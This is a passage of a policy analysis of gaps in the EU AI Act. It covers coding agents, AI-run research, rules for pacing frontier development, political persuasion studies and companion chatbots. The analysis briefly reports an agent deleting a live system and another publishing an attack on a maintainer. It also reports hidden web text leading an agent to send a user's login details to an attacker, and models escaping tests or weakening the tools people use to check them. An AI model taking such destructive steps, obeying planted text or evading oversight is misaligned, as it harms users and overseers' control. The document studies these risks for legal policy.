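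| Amazon's coding agent Kiro deletes a live system, and part of its cloud service fails for 13 hours (December 2025) | Incident reporting under EU cybersecurity law | Coding is not a high-risk use |
| An agent writes and publishes an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code (February 2026) | National defamation law | A private owner is not a deployer |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send its user's login details to an attacker | Criminal law for the attacker; data protection law | The AI Act's cybersecurity duty for systems covers only high-risk ones |

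Amazon disputes the account of the Kiro outage and blames an employee's access settings. Even if Amazon is right, the case shows how much depends on the permissions people give an agent. The Act has no rule on these permissions outside the high-risk list.

### What kind of gap this is

Some agents fall into an ordinary gap in Annex III, the Act's high-risk list. An agent that chooses a household's insurance, for example, might be an unlisted use under the heading on essential services. Listing personal agents as a whole would require a new heading, but one such as "personal assistance" would miss the source of the danger, which is an agent's authority to spend money, send messages and delete data. That authority is the same whether the agent is booking a holiday or paying a supplier. Annex III regulates purposes rather than authority, so it is unsuited to personal agents.

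The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fall into the same kind of gap for a different reason, which is that the law would have to govern a developer's conduct before it sells anything. The rules on general-purpose models may already do so, and the Commission's investigations would test whether they do. Defining "agent" would not help, because the research exclusion would apply to agents too.

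### What people foresaw

Gardhouse and Oueslati write that legislators could not have considered these risks, because capable agents appeared only after the drafting. They are right about when the capability appeared. When Parliament settled its position in June 2023, the best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes.

Lawyers have debated how the law should treat autonomous agents since at least 2011, when Samir Chopra and Laurence White published *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. In February 2023, Alan Chan and colleagues warned in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* about systems that pursue goals over long periods and act without a human intermediary. A month later, OpenAI reported that outside testers had checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and that the model had failed to do so.

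The negotiators were aware of this debate. Annex XIII makes a model's autonomy and tools a reason to treat it as a systemic risk, and a recital mentions models that copy themselves. The negotiators foresaw dangerous autonomy in the most powerful models but wrote nothing about autonomy in ordinary products.

### Rules for agents elsewhere

American law has had a narrow category for software agents since 1999. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person's review, and allows such programs to make binding contracts. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

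Singapore published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access, decide which actions need a person's approval, and name the people responsible. None of these measures requires a company to test or register an agent before selling it. However, California's rule shows that legislators can deal with divided responsibility without first defining "agent".

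### How likely a separate category is to be needed

The EU may need a separate legal category for personal agents, defined by their power to act for a user and with its own duties. The estimates below are judgements, and the last is the weakest.

| Step | Estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The capability has arrived | 1 | Such agents are on sale |
| A tenth of EU adults let an agent spend money or send messages for them by the end of 2028 | 0.8 | Companies can add agents to products people already use |
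| If so, authorities in at least three member states document serious harm by the end of 2030 | 0.7 | Access to money and email attracts fraudsters, and rare failures add up over millions of users |
| If so, existing law will have left that harm without adequate duties | 0.4 | Other laws cover much of it, and officials can still improve standards and guidelines |

The product is 0.22, which would justify a category only if a false alarm caused less than about a fifth of the loss that the category would prevent. A category for all agents would probably fail that test, because so many AI products now use tools. A narrower one, covering agents that can make payments or take other irreversible steps without approval, would impose a much smaller burden. It seems worthwhile to draft that definition now, but not yet to propose it as law.

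The estimate for the last step could change substantially. If the Commission's final guidelines make providers block high-risk uses in practice, and the technical standards cover spending limits and irreversible actions, the estimate should fall to 0.2 and the total to 11%. However, standards for high-risk systems would not bind an AI travel agent whose provider had properly excluded high-risk uses. If most providers do that, and the Commission's next reviews find many serious incidents with personal agents that no existing duty covers, the estimate should rise to about 0.7 and the total to 39%.

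The outcome of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases should barely change this figure, because it concerns companies' legal duties before a product exists. If a court decided that the research exclusion covers tests that escape, legislators would have to narrow the exclusion.

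## Research carried out by AI

Leading AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, sometimes for months before anyone outside can use them. Most of the AI Act's duties begin with a sale, so a model doing this work could cause harm before they apply.

AI-run research here means research on AI systems in which AI does most of the work, including designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results. Its end point is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet".

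The worry is a feedback loop in which better models speed up AI research and faster research produces better models sooner. The loop sustains itself only if each gain in research speed outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. If the loop did sustain itself, a company's models could become too capable for its tests and monitoring within months. A model with unwanted aims might also pass them to its successor or weaken the tools people use to check it.

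### How far it has come

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI.

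Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

In another experiment, Anthropic's agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

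The time people still spend on a project limits how much AI can speed it up. If AI does a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. With f = 0.8 and s = 10, the project goes 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make it go more than 5 times as fast unless it also took over some of the remaining work. The speed of AI-run research therefore depends heavily on whether models can make the judgements people still make, such as which experiment to run next.

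Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of that judgement separately from coding. They wrote eight research problems on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test described an experiment, and a coding agent, the same one in every run, carried it out on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported the results. The model then designed the next experiment, and the process repeated until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same limits, and their best attempt on each problem became the baseline.

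The main score, the compute multiplier, is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025; before that, it doubled every 14 months. The quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing it took, has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

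The tasks suit AI because the feedback is quick and the score is clear. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check that a gain was more than noise, as the best experts took care to do. None of 540 submissions from the models contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this is little evidence about the gap between people and AI on such tasks.

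*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on Epoch AI's own daily work, including planning research projects. The two leading models scored 65% on average in October. In the November round, Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

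The best evidence on the overall effect of AI on research inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that an index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data produced estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models produced an estimate of 1.4.

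METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. The index measures well-defined tasks, so the effect on abilities that are harder to score could be smaller. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

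### What the AI Act covers before a release

Suppose a company in San Francisco finishes training a model in January and releases it in June. In between, thousands of copies of the model write training code, choose data and run experiments for its successor. Under the AI Act, the company's duties during those five months depend mainly on two exclusions.

The exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6) applies only if research is a model's sole purpose. The January model would probably not qualify, since the company intends to sell it. A model that the company never sold and used only to study AI would be more likely to qualify, although the drafters presumably had universities and public laboratories in mind.

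The exclusion in Article 2(8) for work before release is wider. In the example it applies twice, because the January model is unreleased and is developing another unreleased model.

Two other parts of the text support different conclusions about whether the Act covers internal use. According to a recital, a provider's duties should not apply when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release.

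The Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it internally for something essential to a product the company sells. The Commission could argue that a model that writes most of a company's code is essential to the company's products. The company could answer that the work happened in California, and that the Act applies to models placed on the EU market. No court has decided this question.

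The legal position is clearer after June, once the January model is on the EU market. Its provider must then assess and reduce the systemic risks from its development and use, which would seem to include its use in work on the successor. The successor itself is still excluded. A company could therefore release modest models, keep its strongest ones for internal use, and have very few legal obligations for those.

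The voluntary Code of Practice is more explicit about the danger. It identifies models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems as a way people could lose control, and it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories also commit to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. However, the code cannot create duties for work that the Act excludes.

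In its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission promised to give priority to guidance on both exclusions. Its examples were medicines and medical devices, whose makers wanted to know how far the exclusions protect them. Guidance written for drug trials may do little to clarify how the exclusions apply to AI laboratories. The Commission could also use the guidance to explain when internal use counts as putting a model into service, but it could not narrow an exclusion written into the Act.

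The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In November, several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

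### Why a list of uses cannot hold it

Adding "AI research" to Annex III would achieve almost nothing. The exclusions in Article 2 apply to the whole Act, so they would override a new entry, and the Commission has no power to change them by delegated act.

Even without the exclusions, a use-based entry would describe the wrong thing. An unreleased model has no sales material or instructions stating its purpose, and it does many of the same tasks as an ordinary coding assistant, such as fixing bugs and running tests. A student who uses a chatbot to train a tiny model for homework is also doing AI research with AI. The danger depends on how capable the model is, how much of the work it does, and whether the company can still check the results, so a useful category would have to cover developers of the most capable models and their conduct.

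### American rules on internal use

California created a category of this kind with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. The act covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those assessments, normally every three months.

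California's SB 53 does not limit research carried out by AI. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company that tripled its pace of research would not have to report this unless it saw a risk of that size. The summaries that companies submit to the state are confidential, and the state cannot order a company to stop. Still, officials in California may know more about a laboratory's unreleased models than officials in Brussels do.

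| Rule | Does it reach a model before release? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly, and lawyers disagree how far | Exclusions for research and development |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, including internal use | Requires plans and reports, and sets no limit on the research |
| RAISE Act (New York), due to apply from January 2027 | Largely follows California | Same approach, with incident reports within 72 hours |
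| Federal framework of 2026 | Gives the government early access before release | Voluntary and unpublished |

Federal intervention has so far focused on who can use AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found abilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. The letter to Anthropic restricted some internal use by barring the company's foreign employees from using the models, but American staff could have used them to build stronger ones.

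### Proposals to limit the pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories. Willison later reported 1,324, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

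The letter does not call for a pause or define "automated AI development", so a legislator could not use it as a draft law. In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law in November with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace AI development as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the next generation. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day period for itself and said it may grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*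 (The Straits Times, 2026).

The more a new AI model speeds up research, the more progress is lost during a waiting period before staff can use it. If the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, staff who continue at the old speed lose a third of the progress they could have made during the wait. They lose about 5 days of progress at the new speed in a 14-day wait, and 30 days in a 90-day wait. If the model made research ten times as fast, they would lose about 13 and 81 days.

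The waiting period also limits how many generations of models can build on one another in a year. A 90-day period allows at most four, however good the models become, while Anthropic's 14-day period allows 26. Anthropic's period would therefore do little to slow the runaway loop it is meant to prevent. It is probably more useful for guaranteeing that people have two weeks to examine a model before it starts work on the next.

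The rule would need to define a "much stronger" model, and companies could try to stay below that threshold, much as Nvidia built chips to fit just under the export limit. Several small upgrades might add up to a large one without triggering a wait. Lorica also asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Few people would count a model that corrects spelling in a research note, and most would count one that designs the training run, but much of the daily work lies in between.

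Critics disagree about whether the plan is too strong or too weak. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had also criticised Anthropic over the Fable 5 jailbreak, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. The charge has some force, because Anthropic can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and if every company waits equally, the leader keeps its lead. But a rule limited to the strongest models would not bind most start-ups, and it would delay the leaders' own research most.

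In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank examiners. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank examiners matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also points out that Amodei, despite his concern, did not delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November.

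Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. But a voluntary delay lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and the difference between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei, its chief executive, recommends supports Karpf's case for legal force. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practice badly inadequate, but agrees with Amodei in opposing a federal law that would stop states from going further.

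In late November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the measure, suggested by Pachocki, is perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and perplexity is exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability it gave to the one that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. A company can calculate perplexity during training, before anybody uses the model for research, which makes it attractive for a rule about what happens inside a laboratory.

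Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model a much better researcher without making it better at predicting text. This objection is convincing even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI. Perplexity might serve as one warning among several, but using it as the sole threshold would repeat the mistake of the link-speed limit in the 2022 chip rule.

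### Signs that a category is needed

Most signs of AI-run research are visible only from inside a company.

| Sign | Public evidence so far | Who can see it first |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve faster than staff and computing explain | About 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic | The company and any assessors it admits |
| AI chooses the research problems | People still choose them | The company |
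| AI produces research ideas that are new to the literature | None in the *TasteVal* submissions | Anyone who runs a suitable test |
| Companies keep their strongest models inside for longer | Anthropic recently paused general releases of new frontier models | The company |
| Unreleased models cause incidents | The Commission is questioning two companies | The company, until it reports |

A pause in releases may be a sensible precaution, but it also lengthens the period in which the company uses the model while the AI Act's exclusions apply.

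Outside assessments depend heavily on the companies' cooperation, as METR's shows. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a legal duty had begun at a factor of two, whether it applied would have depended on how that figure was rounded.

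The probability that the EU will need a new category can be estimated as before, but without the step on widespread use, because a single company can do the damage. The figures are again judgements.

- The chance that, by the end of 2028, outside assessors find a leading developer improving its models at three times the 2024–25 rate, mainly because of AI, is perhaps 0.7. METR's central estimate is already near two.
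- If that happens, the chance that an unreleased model causes an incident by the end of 2030 that meets the Act's definition of a serious one is perhaps 0.4. Models have already escaped from tests, but the harm so far has been limited.
- The chance that existing EU law would then have left the harm without adequate duties is perhaps 0.7, because of the exclusions.

The product is 0.20. Whether that is high enough to justify a legal duty depends on the duty. Reports on internal use would add little work, since only a handful of companies would have to write them and those companies already do so for California, so a one-in-five chance easily justifies requiring them. A 90-day waiting period would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, and it would prevent less harm if companies elsewhere did not wait. The case for requiring the wait by law would become much stronger if an outside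 assessor found that the pace had tripled, or if an unreleased model did serious harm.

Time is the other difficulty, because the median delay from a triggering event to new rules in earlier cases was 19 months. Over 19 months, an ability that doubles every 3 months grows about 80-fold, and one that doubles every 14.6 months grows about 2.5-fold. *TasteVal* gives both rates for the same models, depending on whether one measures the computing they save or the quality of what they produce. Jaffe and Sherburn call such extrapolations naive, but even the slower rate would leave little time for a legislator who waited for an incident before starting to draft.

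## Persuasion at scale and AI companions

The AI Act anticipates the use of AI to influence people, whereas none of its entries names AI agents or AI-run research. It bans some forms of manipulation, lists election influence as a high-risk use, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. These provisions cover a party's campaign chatbot quite well but hardly cover a chatbot that somebody uses as a friend.

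### The provisions on influence

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The technique must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same threshold of harm. According to a recital, the harm may build up over time.

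Point 8(b) of Annex III covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans canvassing routes. The disclosure duties in Article 50 took effect in August 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). The code of practice for general-purpose models defines "harmful manipulation" as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers.

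Two hypothetical products illustrate the scope of these provisions. A political party puts a chatbot on its website, labels it as the party's AI, and has it argue with visitors using only accurate claims. A company sells an app that acts as a friend, remembers every conversation, and tells users who stay away that it missed them. Some users come to rely on it and stop seeing other people.

| Provision | Party chatbot | Companion app |
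|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | No, because open and accurate argument does not impair an informed decision | Only if the design is manipulative and does significant harm |
| Article 5(1)(b), vulnerable people | No | Possibly for children; loneliness alone probably does not count |
| Annex III, point 8(b), elections | Yes | No |
| Annex III, point 1(c), emotion recognition | No | Only if it reads emotions from biometric data such as the voice |
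| Article 50, disclosure | Yes | Yes, though users already know it is an AI |
| Code of practice | Covers the underlying model | Covers the underlying model, but dependence may not count as strategic distortion |

### What one conversation can do

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 people talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power, according to a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Other methods mattered more, with further training after the main run raising persuasiveness by as much as 51% and better instructions by as much as 27%.

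The AI Act identifies dangerous models by training compute, but a developer can make a modest model much more persuasive without coming near the Act's threshold.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive made it less accurate. The party chatbot that uses only accurate arguments is therefore an idealised case. A campaign that trained its chatbot purely to persuade would probably make it less truthful, and false claims that nobody intended might not count as a deceptive technique under Article 5.

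*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* the same month, tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. Participants talked with an AI that was randomly assigned to support one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. More than 2,000 Americans took part. After about six minutes, the AI that argued for Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The effects were larger than those of typical video adverts, and in Canada and Poland they reached about 10 points.

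Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain. If people change their minds even when they know this, the Article 50 requirement to tell them they are talking to an AI will not offer much protection.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, with winners of a persuasion tournament, and with elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

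### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much an AI persuades people who use it for their own purposes.

Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without that instruction, but after eight weeks one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

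| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 (interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (interval 16.9 to 24.9) |

The hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The persuasion also had little effect when it did happen. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more. In a typical conversation the chatbot spent 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 when it persuaded openly.

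The tenfold difference somewhat overstates the strength of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately after the conversation. In a side experiment on social media, 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. If the same share of the 0.36 lasted, open persuasion would still be about six times as strong.

Participants in the hidden group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it detectably less during the study. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably lose more customers.

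Velez and colleagues suggest that a determined company might persuade people more effectively, because the study changed only the chatbot's instructions, kept those restrained, and did not train it to persuade. They also suggest that the effects could be smaller in practice. Few people have firm views on basic income, so their opinions on it should be easier to shift than a vote for president, and the study paid people to use the chatbot regularly.

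### From conversations to votes

A campaign's gain depends on the share of voters it talks to and the effect of each conversation. The winner of Poland's 2025 presidential election took 50.9% of the vote, so the loser needed to win over about 0.9% of voters. If one conversation moved votes by 21 points, the losing campaign would have had to talk to about 4% of all voters. With an effect of 4 points, it would have had to talk to more than a fifth.

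AI makes each conversation with a voter very cheap, but canvassing still requires a willing listener. In late September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Earlier, Kalla and Broockman had found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in 49 field experiments in American general elections.

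A company that secretly steered its assistant would already have an audience. If 30% of voters used the assistant, a one-point effect among them would shift the overall vote by 0.3 points. That could decide a very close election, but the estimate is also consistent with no effect. Reach could grow as people use chatbots for more of their daily lives, so the small effect in 2026 is weak evidence about the effect in 2030.

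### Open campaigns and hidden steering

From December 2027, the party's chatbot will be high-risk under point 8(b), whether or not its arguments are true. The party, or whoever built the chatbot, will have to meet all the high-risk duties for a product that does roughly what a well-informed canvasser does.

A company that secretly steered a general assistant, as Velez and colleagues did, might have fewer duties. Its sales material would describe an assistant, not a tool for winning elections. The assistant could argue about a policy such as basic income without mentioning a vote, and would then fall outside point 8(b) unless there were a referendum. Users would know they were talking to an AI, so the company would satisfy Article 50 without revealing the assistant's instructions. The hidden instruction might count as a deceptive technique under Article 5, but an authority would have to show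 significant harm, which is hard when the average user's opinion has moved by a twentieth of a point.

Other rules narrow this gap. The code of practice gives particular weight to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks from it, including risks to elections. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders can detect covert steering by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more politicised. Some cases are obvious without an audit, as in May 2025, when xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

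The political disinformation that the European Commission found in its first annual review is a different problem. Most of the incidents involved deepfake videos and images. They probably did not clearly match a listed use because the makers of image generators do not intend them for elections, even if some users apply them that way. The Commission noted that Article 50, the Digital Services Act and the EU's regulation on political advertising partly address the problem. It promised to clarify in its classification guidelines whether some of these systems count as intended to influence voters. If they don't, the gap is relatively easy to close, because the Commission could add a use under the existing heading by delegated act.

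### Companions

The Commission found that most companions and self-help chatbots match none of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. One exception is chatbots that recognise emotions, but the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data. An app that detects sadness in a user's voice may therefore be high-risk, while one that infers it from typed messages is not.

The bans also fit companions badly because they cover techniques that distort a decision. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a companion that remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, and encourages them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. No single message is obviously harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the app at the expense of friends. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could apply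 because of the child's age. The argument is harder for a lonely adult, because the recital's examples of a vulnerable social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of a minority.

The Commission suggested that disclosure might reduce some of the psychological impact. Disclosure may help people who are unsure what they are talking to, but someone who pays for an AI friend already knows it is an AI.

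Many young people use AI companions. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17, in which 16% of the 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI companions. Half of regular users of all ages reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of everyone surveyed, though Galissaire acknowledges that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion. In a British survey described by Tech Policy Press, about 79% of 1,279 teenagers aged 13 to 18 had used an AI companion. The 16% and 79% figures differ partly because the surveys covered different ages, and because the French figure measures regular use while the British one measures any use.

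### New categories for companion chatbots

In May 2026, the European Parliament researchers Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote that very few countries had proposed legislation on AI companions and that the EU had no framework specific to them. On 17 September, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a regulation to protect minors online that includes rules for AI companions and general chatbots. Only four months earlier, the Commission's review had recommended monitoring companions "in the coming years".

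| Law | Status | Whom it mainly protects | Typical duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Applies since January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Follow a protocol when users express suicidal thoughts; remind minors to take breaks |
| S9051B (New York) | Signed October 2026 | Under-18s | Restrict twelve kinds of feature, including simulated emotions and flattery |
| Rules on human-like AI (China) | Draft published December 2025 | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people | Warn users after two hours; intervene when they show signs of dependence |
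| KIDS Act (EU) | Proposed September 2026 | Under-18s | Avoid designs likely to create emotional dependence; assess risks before release |

All four define the category mainly by how a chatbot behaves. California's definition, for example, covers a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions, with exceptions for customer service and some other uses. A company might avoid Annex III by changing its advertising, but it can't avoid this kind of definition that way. The definitions can also cover more than apps sold as friends. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that New York's definition covers general assistants, and that every user will get the child's version until the company establishes that they are an adult.

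This breadth has drawbacks. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states and warns of a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children much. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The KIDS Act's treatment of memory shows how difficult it is to write design rules. By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor told it in earlier conversations, because memory makes the relationship feel continuous. But a chatbot is more dangerous if it forgets that a minor mentioned suicide the night before, so the proposal makes an exception for safety. Roeingh also points out that the proposal does not expressly address how companies train models, although training can make a chatbot agreeable and seemingly affectionate even if nobody designed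 it as a friend.

The proposal would generally bar children under 13 from holding social media accounts, but it sets no minimum age for companions. Parents would instead control younger children's access to chatbots. In a November 2025 resolution, the European Parliament had asked for a default age limit of 16 that covered companions posing risks to minors, so the two institutions may disagree.

Galissaire (2026) writes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the national authorities and the AI Office that supervise the AI Act would enforce the rules on chatbots. The EU would thus gain a category for companions without changing Annex III. The category would come late, since the critic who warned that people would use chatbots as therapists did so in November 2021, 58 months before the proposal, and Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it. It would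 also cover adults only if a company had not checked their age.

### A list that got shorter

OpenAI has also removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules. The framework, published in December 2023, originally covered persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rules barred the company from releasing a model that still rated "high" on any of these after safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" on persuasion and "low" on the other three.

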